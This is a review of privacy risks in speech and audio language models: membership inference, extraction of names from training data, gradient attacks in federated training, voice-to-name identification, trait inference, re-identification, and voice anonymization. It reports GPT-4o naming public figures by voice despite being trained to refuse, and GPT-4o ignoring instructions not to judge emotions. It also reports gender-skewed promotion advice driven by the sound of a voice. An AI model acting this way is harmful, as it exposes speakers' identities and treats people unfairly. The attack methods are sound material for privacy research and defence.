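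| Dataset | Attack on Audio Flamingo 3 | Attack on Music Flamingo | Blind: file statistics | Blind: words | Blind: acoustics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 0.938 | 0.709 | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.998 |
| GigaSpeech (mixed speech) | 0.876 | 0.905 | 0.719 | 0.756 | 0.789 |
| TED-LIUM (talks) | 0.700 | 0.689 | 0.649 | 0.857 | 0.987 |
| VoxPopuli (parliament) | 0.620 | 0.681 | 0.551 | 0.603 | 0.667 |
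| SPGISpeech (financial calls) | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.516 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| CochlScene (everyday scenes) | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.523 | 0.653 | 0.593 |
| NSynth (musical notes) | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.527 | 0.617 | 0.627 |
| Clotho (sound clips) | 0.524 | 0.489 | 0.511 | 0.471 | 0.482 |

On LibriSpeech, a simple classifier using only acoustic features outperforms the attack, whose AUC of 0.938 would normally count as severe leakage. The classifier's scores correlate at 0.78 with the attack's. Dong and colleagues also ran the attack on pairs of datasets using only training recordings, so that every item was a member, and in some pairings it still separated the two datasets perfectly. On SPGISpeech, where the member and non-member splits are similar, the attack did little better than chance.

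The GigaSpeech result is less clear because the attack beats every baseline, which may partly reflect real memorization. But the baselines are simple linear classifiers, each limited to one kind of feature, so they give only a lower bound on how much the splits differ. A stronger blind classifier might match the attack.

The models may still remember something despite the near-chance result on SPGISpeech. That attack relied on the model's confidence in its own transcript, whereas Teixeira and colleagues got their best recording-level results by scoring the correct transcript.

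### Does a model bind a voice to its words?

To find out what the remaining signal consisted of, Dong and colleagues took the datasets they considered relatively clean and replaced the original audio with silence, noise, or the same words read by a speech synthesizer in another voice. On VoxPopuli, the synthesized voice lowered the attack's AUC from 0.620 to 0.484 for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 0.681 to 0.498 for Music Flamingo. Silence and noise lowered it almost as much. Dong and colleagues concluded that the models remember the pairing of a particular voice with particular words, not either one alone. They call the resulting risk "linkage leakage", because such a model could connect a person to something she said.

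If this is right, a developer could break the link by disguising the voices before training. But the evidence is thin. SPGISpeech and Clotho, the two datasets with baselines close to 0.5, had almost no signal to explain. NSynth contains musical notes, and Dong and colleagues did not resynthesize it. The remaining dataset, VoxPopuli, has an acoustic baseline of 0.667, which is higher than the attack's score on one of the models and nearly as high as its score on the other.

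Besides replacing the voice, resynthesis removes the effects of the original microphone and room, the background noise and the pace of speaking. An attack that detected differences in recording conditions between the two splits would therefore have collapsed in the same way. On VoxPopuli, however, the attack scores hardly correlate with the acoustic baseline's scores (0.07 and 0.08), so the two don't seem to depend on the same cues. This makes recording conditions a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out, since the attack could be using cues that a linear classifier misses.

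To show binding, an experimenter would need to vary voice and words separately, by having training speakers say new sentences and new speakers say the training sentences under similar recording conditions. Recordings of training speakers saying new sentences would also provide a speaker-level test. Dong and colleagues ran no such test, and all their results concern single recordings. It is therefore still unknown whether either model retains a trace of Moen that would show up in a new clip. In the talk *Privacy Leakage in Speech Models*, Thakkar (2025), a privacy researcher at OpenAI, lists person-level attacks on models trained on several kinds of data as a goal for future work.

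### Which earlier results would survive

The 2022 results on self-supervised encoders are the most doubtful. Tseng and colleagues compared a LibriSpeech training set with LibriSpeech's development and test sets, and Dong and colleagues' blind classifier reached 0.998 on a similar comparison. Tseng and colleagues got similar results with VCTK as the non-members and took this as evidence that the choice of non-members didn't matter, but a different corpus should be even easier to tell apart from the training set. Their attack also worked on reversed audio, but reversing audio preserves its loudness, background noise and average spectrum, so this result fits an attack that detects differences between the recordings as well as it fits memory. Only a blind baseline on the same files would settle this, because the two teams may have prepared the corpus differently.

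Chen and colleagues ran the simple similarity score from the 2022 attack against their speaker recognizers, with members and non-members drawn from the same pool of speakers, and got AUCs from 0.624 to 0.974. The score evidently can detect memorization in this different kind of model, though far from perfectly.

Their own results should hold, since dividing a single pool of speakers leaves no systematic difference for a blind classifier to detect. But clips of one person often share a microphone and a room, and a recognizer may have learned those as well as the voice. This doesn't matter for Moen's claim that a company used her recordings, but it does if she wants to know whether a model will respond differently to her on a new phone.

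The recording-level results of Teixeira and colleagues also look sound, because the same speakers appear in both the member and non-member recordings. Their speaker-level results are harder to judge, because they do not state which part of LibriSpeech the non-member speakers came from.

The most convincing recent evidence comes from voice cloning. *Hearing the Whispers* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three public zero-shot systems, CosyVoice2, F5-TTS and XTTS-v2, which means it continued their training on a smaller dataset. That dataset contained recordings of randomly chosen speakers, and other speakers from the same corpus served as non-members. The attack gives the model a recording and its transcript, then asks it to say the same words in the same voice. The copy tends to be closer to the original for a training speaker than for a stranger, and a speaker verifier can measure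 the difference. A good copy alone doesn't prove that the model was trained on the speaker.

The speaker-level AUC ranged from 0.841 to nearly 1. It rose with the number of clips available, from about 0.87 with one clip to 0.96 with three, and levelled off near 1 with seven to nine. With that many clips, the attack identified about 95% of members at a false alarm rate of 1%. These figures somewhat overstate how well the attack works on new clips, because Cai and colleagues drew the members' test clips from the same pool as the training clips, and some could have been in both. The recording-level attack had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 and still worked when every non-member recording came from a speaker in the training data, so the systems had memorized particular recordings as well as voices.

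Cai and colleagues also traced speaker-level and recording-level leakage mostly to different parts of CosyVoice2. The system has a language model that chooses acoustic tokens and a decoder that turns them into sound. Fine-tuning the decoder alone produced almost as much speaker-level leakage as fine-tuning both parts. Fine-tuning the language model alone gave a speaker-level AUC of only 0.728 but accounted for most of the recording-level leakage. A developer who edits only one part may therefore remove one kind of memory and leave the other.

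Degrading the input audio did not stop the attack, and ending the fine-tuning early weakened it only somewhat. Differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise, reduced both AUCs to between 0.52 and 0.54. Cai and colleagues warn that this protection typically lowers speech quality.

All of this concerns fine-tuning, in which a model processes a few thousand recordings many times. Audio Flamingo 3 and other large models train on far more data and often process each item only once or a few times. Strong leakage after fine-tuning would therefore be consistent with almost none after large-scale training.

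### Planted recordings and hidden words

Researchers who control the training can avoid mismatched groups by planting test recordings, known as canaries, in the training data and comparing them with similar recordings they left out. Thakkar describes such an audit of a speech recognizer with 600 million weights. The canaries were random seven-word sequences that a speech synthesizer read aloud, and each appeared in the training data between 1 and 16 times. At normal speed, the recognizer transcribed new sequences just as well as the canaries, so the test failed. At four times normal speed, it could transcribe only sequences it had trained on, which revealed the memorization.

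The audit expresses memory as exposure. The investigator ranks a canary among 20,000 unused sequences by how accurately the recognizer transcribes each, and calculates:

exposure = log₂(number of unused sequences / rank of the canary)

A canary in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1, so a value near 1 shows no sign of memorization. Canaries that occurred 16 times reached 13.5, out of a maximum of about 14.3. Clipping, which caps each example's influence on the weights, reduced this to 1.0 and raised the word error rate only from 4.00% to 4.09%, but it halved the speed of training. Clipping the average of a few examples instead left an exposure of 2.1 with no loss of speed or accuracy. Because the voices were synthetic, these canaries measure memorization of unusual recordings with their transcripts. A similar audit for speakers would need speakers planted in the training data.

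Speech models can also reveal what people said. *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (Amid, Thakkar and Beaufays, 2022) introduced noise masking, in which the attacker covers part of a sentence with noise and checks whether the recognizer fills the gap with words from its training data. The paper tested this on names in LibriSpeech.

The method needs a model that outputs text, but Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024), in *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, extended it to encoders trained only on audio. They fine-tuned an encoder to transcribe speech, using data from which they had removed sentences with names after a title such as "mister". Any correct name therefore had to come from the earlier training on audio. The attack recovered the exact name in about 1.5% of the training sentences tested, and produced some name, right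 or wrong, in 11–14%. When the attacker kept only the most promising answers, up to 8.5% of them were exactly right.

Removing sentences with names from the encoder's training data reduced exact recovery to between 0% and 0.3%, and adding both noise and silences to the training audio did about as well. Adding silences alone did not help. Deleting frequently repeated phrases had little consistent effect, since most names weren't repeated often enough. None of these countermeasures significantly reduced how often the model produced any name at all.

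Noise masking recovers words, here the names of characters in the books, but nothing about how the reader sounds. The experiment is still relevant to whether models link voices to words, because the attackers masked the original training recordings. If the model also produced the name when a stranger read the same sentence, its memory would not depend on the original reader's voice. Jagielski and colleagues did not report that comparison.

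### What shared training updates reveal

In federated learning, each person's recordings stay on their device. The device trains the model on them and sends the developer's server only a gradient, which specifies how each weight should change to reduce the error on those recordings, or a full set of updated weights. Either can reveal the speaker's identity.

Dang, Thakkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Method to Reveal Speaker Identity in Distributed ASR Training*, were the first to show that training gradients can reveal a speaker's identity in speech recognition. Their attacker has only the gradient from one training utterance and reconstructs an input that would have produced it. Li, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning*, went on to reconstruct audible sound, rebuilding 400 one-second recordings from the gradients of a small network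 that recognizes ten spoken commands. When the network's input was a mel-spectrogram, a map of energy across frequency and time, a speaker verifier accepted 90.5% of the rebuilt clips as the original speaker. When the input was MFCCs, a more compressed summary, it accepted 2.5%.

The low figure for MFCCs may be due more to the reconstruction method than to any protection they offer. Small errors in MFCCs badly distort the rebuilt sound, so a better reconstruction could change the result. The high figure also depends on favorable conditions, because each gradient came from a single clip. A gradient averaged over many clips should be harder to invert.

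An attacker can recognize a speaker from updated model weights without reconstructing any audio. *Privacy attacks for automatic speech recognition acoustic models* (2021) describes an attack on speech recognizers that were each adapted to one person's speech, using recordings of TED talks. The attacker runs the same unrelated recordings through two adapted recognizers and compares their internal responses, without any speech from the people they were adapted to. This comparison identified whether both recognizers had been adapted to the same person, with an equal error rate (EER) of about 1%. Most of the speaker information was in the first layer. A server that receives separate updates from each device could therefore link those from the same speaker, even without a recording of her. The updates can also reveal her traits.

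## Testing whether a model can name speakers or infer their traits

An audio language model can expose a speaker by naming her or by describing her. It needs a link between her voice and her name to name her, but it can describe her just by associating kinds of voices with kinds of people. It can therefore describe someone who was never in its training data, and a detailed enough description can identify her as surely as a name.

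### Matching a voice to a name

He et al. ran the most direct test of naming, on GPT-4o. They chose 12 public figures and downloaded one to two hours of YouTube video of each, all published after June 2024, by which time GPT-4o's training data had ended. They cut 150 random clips of 5, 10 or 15 seconds from each person's audio. GPT-4o transcribed every clip and guessed the speaker from the transcript. They discarded the clips whose speaker it guessed correctly, gave it the audio of the rest, and took the most common of five answers for each clip.

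| Speaker | Known as | Clips left | Refused | Correct, of clips answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | politician | 31 | 16.1% | 100.0% |
| Kamala Harris | politician | 131 | 6.9% | 72.1% |
| Grant Sanderson | YouTuber | 94 | 7.4% | 70.1% |
| Barack Obama | politician | 92 | 2.2% | 64.4% |
| Vandana Shiva | activist | 131 | 1.5% | 52.7% |
| Samuel Jackson | actor | 123 | 2.4% | 49.2% |
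| Andrew Ng | AI researcher | 130 | 3.1% | 43.7% |
| Billie Eilish | singer | 105 | 10.5% | 42.6% |
| Nikki Glaser | comedian | 145 | 6.9% | 40.7% |
| Fei-Fei Li | AI researcher | 130 | 3.1% | 35.7% |
| Jimmy Donaldson | YouTuber | 95 | 2.3% | 31.8% |
| Ocean Vuong | poet | 139 | 6.5% | 11.5% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice, but the model still named speakers in this test. It had no list of candidates to choose from, so a random guess would almost never be right. Even its result for Ocean Vuong, 15 correct names in 130 answered clips, is far above chance.

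The test shows that GPT-4o learned to link some voices to names, and that it can do so even in recordings it could not have trained on. He and colleagues think it learned these links from multimedia data in which a voice and the speaker's identity occur together. Naming a speaker in this test takes more than a general ability to encode voices, because the model was not given a sample of that person's voice to compare with.

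It is less certain how much of the score comes from the voice alone. The filter removed clips whose words identified the speaker, but not clips whose words only narrowed the possibilities. For example, Sanderson makes videos about mathematics, so when GPT-4o hears a young American man explaining a proof, it might guess Sanderson's name from the topic, accent and gender without recognizing his voice. Having a similar-sounding stranger read the same words would test this, but He and colleagues did not run that control. They also counted only correct names, so the table would look much the same if GPT-4o often misidentified other men who talk about politics as Obama.

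The study does not show how well GPT-4o names private people, since all 12 speakers have many hours of labelled speech online. He and colleagues warn that a similar link could exist for private individuals but did not test it. Their results also give no rule for predicting accuracy on other speakers, because accuracy does not simply rise with fame. Donaldson runs MrBeast, one of the most popular channels on YouTube, but GPT-4o named him less than half as often as Sanderson. Ingrid Moen's audiobooks presumably carry her name, so a model could have learned it along with her voice, but the table gives no way to predict whether it did. Testing this would require volunteers whose named recordings are known to be in the training data.

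### What the 2026 tests add

The more recent evidence on naming is limited. *Omni-DeepSearch* (2026), a benchmark in which models start from an audio clue and search for an answer, includes a clip of the actor Alan Rickman reading a Shakespeare sonnet. The model under test recognized the sonnet but mistook the voice for Ralph Fiennes's, and its search failed. The paper calls identifying a speaker by timbre, accent and style "exceptionally challenging" for such models. However, one failure cannot establish an error rate, and this guess was close, since Fiennes is also a British actor with a refined delivery.

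For people who aren't famous, the user has to supply the name. In *PALM-Bench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave names to 27 ordinary speakers and asked five open models whether, for example, Amy was speaking in a recording. Without any information about Amy's voice, the models scored between 1 and 27 out of 100 on recordings of one speaker. Low scores are expected here because the models had nothing to match the recording against, and they typically answered that they could not tell. Qwen2-Audio, which tended to give a definite answer, scored highest. Adding a written description of Amy's voice to the question raised the scores to between 29 and 52. A description such as "bright female voice" fits many women, so this link between name and voice is much weaker than the one GPT-4o had for Trump.

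Most other tests ask whether two clips have the same speaker. The audio language models that Thebaud and colleagues tested did far worse at this than a dedicated verifier, and results in other languages are no better. *SEA-SpeechBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of clips in six languages spoken in Southeast Asia. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, with 58 out of 100, followed by the open model Qwen3-Omni with 56. GPT-4o scored only 14 because it refused 89.5% of the questions. It got the other 10.5% right, which Liao and colleagues take as a sign that it abstained deliberately, but it may instead have answered only the easy pairs. Either way, its low score is not evidence that it can't tell voices apart.

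A model can also refuse to identify a speaker when the question doesn't ask it to. *HalluAudio* (2026) reports an example in which a GPT-4o audio model was asked what the woman in a recording was saying, though no woman was speaking. The model replied that it could not help with identifying specific speakers.

Some models seem to detect differences between voices that they fail to use. *SpeakerSleuth* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 audio language models five turns by one speaker from a longer dialogue. In two thirds of the cases, software had replaced the voice in one turn with that of someone of the opposite gender or a similar-sounding person. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at spotting these changes, with an average score of 64.7%, where guessing would score 50%. When asked to pick which of three clips best matched the speaker, it was right 81.5% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing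 and 99% for the best speaker embeddings.

The models detected fewer gender switches when Lee and colleagues added the other participants' lines as a transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro's detection rate fell from 71.6% to 46.8%, and GPT-4o's from 32.8% to 6.3%. The dialogue still made sense as text, which apparently led most of the models to treat the speaker as unchanged.

A little training can close much of the gap between audio language models and conventional speaker verifiers. In *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that three open models did little better than guessing at whether two clips recorded on different devices came from the same speaker. They then trained one of the models, Kimi-Audio, on pairs of clips, adjusting only 18 million weights. Its accuracy on same-gender pairs rose from 70% to 95%, compared with 99% for a verifier,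 and it slightly beat the verifier on clips shorter than two seconds. Anyone who can fine-tune an open model can therefore add this ability, even if the original developer didn't intend it. *SpeakerLLM* (2026) describes a model built from the start to compare speakers and explain its judgments in words, and recommends that anyone deploying it obtain consent for the voice data.

The commercial models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and none of the tests repeats the naming experiment on a newer model. The tests measure how well models compare voices they are given, so they can't show whether models have become better or worse at matching famous voices to names since GPT-4o.

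### Inferring traits

A model can infer a speaker's traits without having memorized the speaker. Classifiers can recover traits from a model's hidden states, but a user usually sees only the model's answers. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested those answers by asking 13 models about each of 22,064 clips, mostly from public lectures, without giving any context. It covers eight traits: age, gender, education, income, social stratum, accent, weight and health. The labels come from official biographies and public records, and the researchers discarded any trait they could only infer.

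The nine models that Wang and colleagues class as open inferred gender correctly 92.9% of the time on average. The table gives the share of all questions that a model answered correctly, followed by the share it refused:

| Model | Gender | Accent | Income | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 4.3% / 63.4% | 6.5% / 54.4% | 0.1% / 94.2% | 0% / 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9% / 1.2% | 54.1% / 0.6% | 34.6% / 46.3% | 39.1% / 0.8% |
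| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1% / 1.6% | 39.8% / 16.0% | 6.6% / 61.1% | 3.2% / 43.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71.5% / 0% | 12.1% / 0% | 25.6% / 2.9% | 15.9% / 0.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 96.4% / 0.2% | 28.4% / 0.1% | 61.2% / 0.4% | 40.3% / 0% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 89.7% / 4.7% | 22.1% / 0.2% | 1.1% / 95.5% | 8.1% / 46.7% |
| MERaLiON | 96.4% / 0% | 12.5% / 0.4% | 51.7% / 0% | 4.1% / 0% |
| Average of the nine open models | 92.9% / 0.6% | 25.9% / 0.1% | 25.9% / 20.1% | 25.0% / 11.5% |

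Only GPT-4o Audio refused most questions about gender. It refused 63.4% of them and answered 4.3% correctly. The remaining third or so were neither refusals nor correct answers. A model that tried to answer would rarely get a speaker's gender wrong that often, so many of these replies were probably evasions that the automatic judge did not count as refusals.

To check that the answers came from the voice rather than the words, Wang and colleagues also gave the models transcripts alone. For each trait, even the best transcript-only score was below random guessing and well below the score with audio. Refusals count as wrong answers, so scores below chance suggest that the models mostly declined to guess from text. The control therefore shows that the models answer on the basis of sound, but a lecturer's words may still contain clues to her education or income.

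A model can also score well because its default answers happen to be correct. Wang and colleagues asked the same questions with empty audio to find each model's default answers. Like Gemini 2.5 Pro and other strong models, MERaLiON scored high on income (51.7%), but its answers hardly differed from those it gave to empty audio. Qwen3-Omni-Flash also had strong default answers, but it moved away from them when it received a voice, which is better evidence that it was using the sound. Accent scores need a baseline too. Gemini 3 Flash identified the speaker's accent correctly about 85% of the time in the test by Thebaud and colleagues, but 64% of the speakers were American.

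Asking for step-by-step reasoning made some models more accurate and others less accurate. It raised Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy on accent by 22.1 percentage points but lowered Kimi-Audio's accuracy on income. Instructing models not to infer personal traits raised the average refusal rate across six models from 27.8% to 99.9% for income and from 5.2% to 58.0% for education, but left it at 0.9% for gender.

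The language of the question also matters. Qwen3-Omni scored 95.8 out of 100 when Liao and colleagues asked about a speaker's gender in English, but 65.4 when they asked in Southeast Asian languages. A test in English alone can therefore misrepresent what a model reveals in other languages. Age was much harder to infer, and no model scored above 40 at sorting speakers into teenagers, adults and seniors.

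### Traits that change the answer

A model can use a speaker's traits without being asked about them. In a study by He and colleagues, 43 synthetic voices, 20 male and 23 female, spoke the sentence "I consider myself a great construction worker", and GPT-4o advised whether to promote the speaker to a senior position. It recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 34.8% of the female ones. With "makeup salesperson" in place of "construction worker", the figures were 45% and 26%.

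The words were identical, so the differences must come from the sound of the voices. A system that passed only a transcript to the language model could not have produced them. The evidence for a bias against women specifically is weaker. The figures for construction workers amount to 13 of 20 men and 8 of 23 women, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test). He and colleagues also found less bias, or none, in some variations of the scenario. The results do show that two people giving the same answer can get different advice, which is a problem in hiring even when the differences don't follow any single trait.

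In another experiment, He and colleagues tested GPT-4o with instructions to refuse to judge emotions in workplaces and schools, where the EU's AI Act largely prohibits such systems. They gave it 174 clips of actors speaking neutral sentences in a happy or an angry voice, in a scenario set in a law office. It refused only 43.1% of the clips, although it always refused when given the text without the sound. When it answered, it correctly labeled 84.6% of the happy clips and 48.3% of the angry ones. With two options, this looks like a tendency to answer "happy" combined with a modest ability to detect anger.

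### Traits in shared training updates

A trait can also leak from a model's weights, with no audio and no conversation. Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, tested what an observer on the server in federated learning could learn from the weights that a phone sends back. The observer follows the training process honestly but also trains shadow models on public recordings of people with known traits. Comparing the new weights with these models shows which group they resemble most. Each task had two options, so guessing would be right about half the time:

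| Trait | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 64% | 63% | 46% |
| Age (18–24 or 35–44) | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Accent (native English or not) | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Dysarthria, a speech disorder | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Calm or angry | 52% | 67% | 83% |

Gender is among the easiest traits to detect in a recording, but it was the hardest to detect here. Al-Ali and colleagues attribute this to the models' original training data, which included plenty of men and women. Training on a clip changes the weights most where the model predicts badly. The original data included few foreign accents, at least for Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, which were trained on audiobooks read by native speakers.

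They tested the explanation by fine-tuning Wav2Vec2 on 137 recordings covering ten accents before sending it to the simulated phones. Without this step, the attack identified the ten accents with at least 90% accuracy. With it, accuracy was at most 20% for each accent. The protection did not extend to other accents, as the attack still recognized Japanese, Polish and Macedonian perfectly, and German and Italian most of the time.

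These figures come from favorable conditions. Each update reflected a single clip, the speakers in the accent and age tests all read the same sentence, and the age test used 70 men. Al-Ali and colleagues also ran no blind baseline, the check that exposed weak membership tests on audio language models. If speakers with different accents recorded themselves with different equipment, the weights could reflect the equipment. Fine-tuning on speakers from the same archive would have taught the model about both, so the drop in accuracy doesn't rule this out.

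### How traits add up to an identity

Many people share any one trait, but far fewer share several. Suppose that a clinic has six employees and one of them leaves an anonymous complaint by voicemail:

| Employee | Gender | Age | Accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moen | woman | over 50 | Norwegian |
| Allen | woman | over 50 | British |
| Brown | woman | over 50 | British |
| Clark | woman | under 50 | British |
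| Davis | man | under 50 | Norwegian |
| Evans | man | under 50 | Norwegian |

Four of the six are women, three are over 50 and three have Norwegian accents, so no single trait identifies Moen. But she is the only woman with a Norwegian accent, so a manager who gets these traits from a model can identify her without comparing her voice with another recording. Clark is also unique, as the only woman under 50, while the other four each share their profile with one colleague.

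The model's mistakes do not necessarily protect speakers' privacy. If it wrongly classifies Brown as under 50, Clark's profile is no longer unique, but Allen's becomes unique even though the model classified her correctly. And if the model makes the same mistake in every recording of Brown, the wrong age links her recordings just as well as the right one would.

Ur Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, measured this effect on 72 celebrities, using gender, three age groups, 29 accents and six professions. For each speaker they counted *k*, the number of people in the group with the same profile, including the speaker, and they considered a *k* of at least 5 acceptable. Based on true traits, 38.9% of the speakers had a unique profile (*k* = 1) and 65.3% had a *k* below 5. They then trained classifiers to infer the traits from an average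 of about 340 clips per speaker. The classifiers were right about gender 99% of the time, age 83%, accent 75% and profession 60%. With the inferred traits, the share of speakers with a unique profile fell to 31.9%, but the share with a *k* below 5 rose slightly to 68.1%, because the errors split up some of the larger groups with a shared profile.

The percentages are high largely because the group is small. Four traits with these categories allow 1,044 combinations for only 72 people. In a city of a million, the same four traits would make far fewer people unique, though an attacker often knows that the speaker belongs to a small group, such as a clinic's staff. Having a unique set of inferred traits also doesn't mean a person has been identified, because the traits may be wrong. A classifier that assigned traits at random would give many people unique profiles without identifying anyone.

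For that reason the re-identification test is more informative. The attacker has one clip of an unknown speaker, infers the four traits, and looks for the same profile among those inferred from other recordings of the 72 people. If several match, the attacker picks one at random. On ordinary speech, the attacker named the right person about 33% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a random guess. The rate was slightly lower, at 28%, when the attacker compared the inferred traits with the true ones. Consistent mistakes, like the one about Brown's age, evidently helped the attacker.

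Ur Rahman and colleagues also tried the attack on speech anonymized by four VoicePrivacy reference systems. The classifiers became much less accurate, falling to between 47% and 80% on gender. Two of the systems left the share of speakers with a unique profile roughly unchanged. The other two reduced the number of speakers with a *k* below 5, but none of the four much changed the number below 10. When the attacker matched against profiles inferred from ordinary recordings, the success rate was between 18% and 29%. This attacker had no access to the anonymization system and had trained the classifiers only on ordinary speech, so a better-informed attacker would probably do better.

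When the attacker instead compared protected speech with the speakers' true traits, the reported success rate was as high as 42%, better than on unprotected speech. This figure is hard to accept because the attacker can name the right person only if all four inferred traits are correct, and the classifier got age right only 36% of the time on speech from that system. Success could exceed 36% only if the calculation left out speakers whose profile matched nobody. The lower figures still show that speech can pass a voice-comparison test while carrying traits that narrow down who is speaking.

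### When an assistant has to tell speakers apart

A shared assistant in a kitchen or a car may need to recognize its users in order to protect them. If Moen tells it about a medical appointment and a housemate later asks what she has planned, it should answer only if the question comes from Moen. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxPrivacy*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, call this interactional privacy. They tested it with 7,107 spoken dialogues in English and Chinese, using synthetic voices. The dialogues come in three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, the user tells the model not to share something with anyone. In the next, the user says something like "Let's keep this between us", and the model should share the secret only with that user. In the hardest, the user gives no instruction, and the model has to work out that the information is private.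 The table gives the accuracy in English:

| Model | Share with nobody | Share only with the owner | Infer that it is private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, given text with speaker labels | 97.3% | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.4% | 76.1% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.9% | 66.1% | 55.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 73.0% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 41.4% | 48.3% | 50.2% |
| Kimi-Audio after fine-tuning | 88.1% | 83.9% | 77.6% |

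In the last two columns, the owner of the secret asks in about half of the dialogues and someone else asks in the rest. A model that ignores the voice will therefore score about 50%, whether it always reveals the secret or never does. The two open models without extra training scored about 50%. They could follow a conversation between two people, since they answered 90–92% of questions correctly when the information was harmless. Results were similar on 586 recordings by 18 volunteers, so the synthetic voices don't explain the failures.

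Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the models mostly lacked usable information about who was speaking, though they conclude that the main obstacle is common sense about what is private, not processing the voice. The first and third rows show the same model, once with text that labels each speaker and once with sound. Its accuracy was lower with sound by 22 points when the user had stated the rule and by 30 points when it had to infer the rule. With the labels in place, having to infer the rule lowered accuracy by only 3 points. Fine-tuning only Kimi-Audio's audio encoder and the layer connecting it to the language model also raised its accuracy from 50% to 84% when the user had stated the rule.

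The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 77.5% when the other person's voice was similar to the owner's, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 66.1% to 60.9%. A clone of the owner's voice would presumably be even harder to reject.

A separate speaker verifier could make the decision instead, and would make far fewer errors than any audio language model in these tests. Wang and colleagues reject this design because every user would have to register in advance, or the assistant would have to keep each person's history separate and could no longer help a household plan together. But in either design, an assistant that decides by voice has to keep some record of each user's voice for at least as long as it keeps the secret.

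## Anonymizing speech and judging whether the speaker is hidden

Voice anonymization alters a recording to keep the words but hide who is speaking. Because this happens before a model receives the speech, it can protect a speaker against several of the four abilities at once. If a company trains only on well-anonymized recordings of Ingrid Moen, its model can't memorize her real voice or connect it with her name, and anyone who clones the voice in those recordings gets one that isn't hers. An operator can also anonymize speech before it reaches a dialogue model. The protection depends on how much of the speaker's identity remains after anonymization, and estimates of that vary greatly with the attacker.

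### Three ways to replace a voice

The standard anonymizer splits speech into words, pitch and speaker, swaps the speaker for an invented one, and recombines them. The oldest VoicePrivacy reference system, B1, works this way. An inner layer of a speech recognizer supplies 256 numbers per time step that describe the speech sounds. Another component tracks the pitch, and a speaker network computes an x-vector, a type of speaker embedding. B1 compares this x-vector with those of a pool of other people, takes the 200 least similar, picks 100 of them at random and averages them into an x-vector that belongs to no real person. A vocoder, a network that generates sound, then turns the speech sounds, the original pitch and the invented x-vector into a new recording.

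Voice conversion gives the recording the voice of a chosen target, usually a real person. A team from Johns Hopkins University entered a simple version in the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge. The encoder WavLM turns Moen's recording and some recordings of the target into vectors. The system replaces each of Moen's vectors with the average of the four most similar vectors from the target's speech, and a vocoder generates sound from the result. The output has the target's voice but keeps the order and timing of Moen's sounds. The Johns Hopkins system draws its targets at random from celebrity interviews. In its tests, *LiveAnon* instead uses one fixed target for every recording, so all users sound alike and the choice of voice can't reveal anything about them. Both methods use a real person's voice, which an invented embedding avoids.

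The most drastic method keeps only the text. In another Johns Hopkins entry, Whisper transcribes the recording and a speech synthesizer reads the transcript aloud in its own voice. This removes the speaker's pitch, rhythm, accent and emotion, but any word that Whisper transcribes incorrectly is also lost.

### What hiding the speaker costs

In the 2024 challenge, 13 teams entered 36 systems (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026). The organizers tested them on audiobook recordings against a semi-informed attacker, who trains a speaker verifier on speech anonymized by the system under attack. On unprotected speech, the equal error rate (EER) was 4.6%. Twenty-eight entries raised it to at least 10%, 21 to at least 20%, 15 to at least 30% and six to at least 40%. Four of the organizers' six reference systems passed 20%, and none reached 40%.

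Entries also had to preserve the words and, for the first time, the speaker's emotion. To measure emotion, the organizers ran a classifier on anonymized clips of ten actors who sounded neutral, sad, angry or happy. They computed the unweighted average recall (UAR), which is the share of clips the classifier gets right within each emotion, averaged over the four. Random guessing gives 25%. The table shows some of the reference systems, whose names begin with B, and some of the entries:

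| System | Method | EER | WER | UAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unprotected speech | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71.1% |
| B2 | Shifts the voice's resonances, with no neural network | 4.5% | 10.0% | 53.5% |
| B1 | Standard pipeline with an averaged x-vector | 6.1% | 2.9% | 42.8% |
| T8-2 | Conversion to a random target | 6.9% | 3.1% | 56.7% |
| B5 | Standard pipeline with compressed speech-sound features | 34.3% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
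| T9 | Conversion to a blend of voices, with emotion features | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61.0% |
| T10-2 | Neural codec with separate speaker, word and emotion features | 40.4% | 3.2% | 60.8% |
| T8-5 | Random choice between T8-1 and T8-2 | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47.1% |
| T8-1 | Transcription and synthesis | 49.5% | 3.8% | 30.6% |

Of the two Johns Hopkins methods, transcription and synthesis (T8-1) hid the speaker almost perfectly, but the emotion classifier's UAR was only 30.6%, barely better than guessing, and it recognized almost none of the sad clips. Conversion to a random target (T8-2) kept most of the emotion but did almost nothing to hide the speaker from this attacker.

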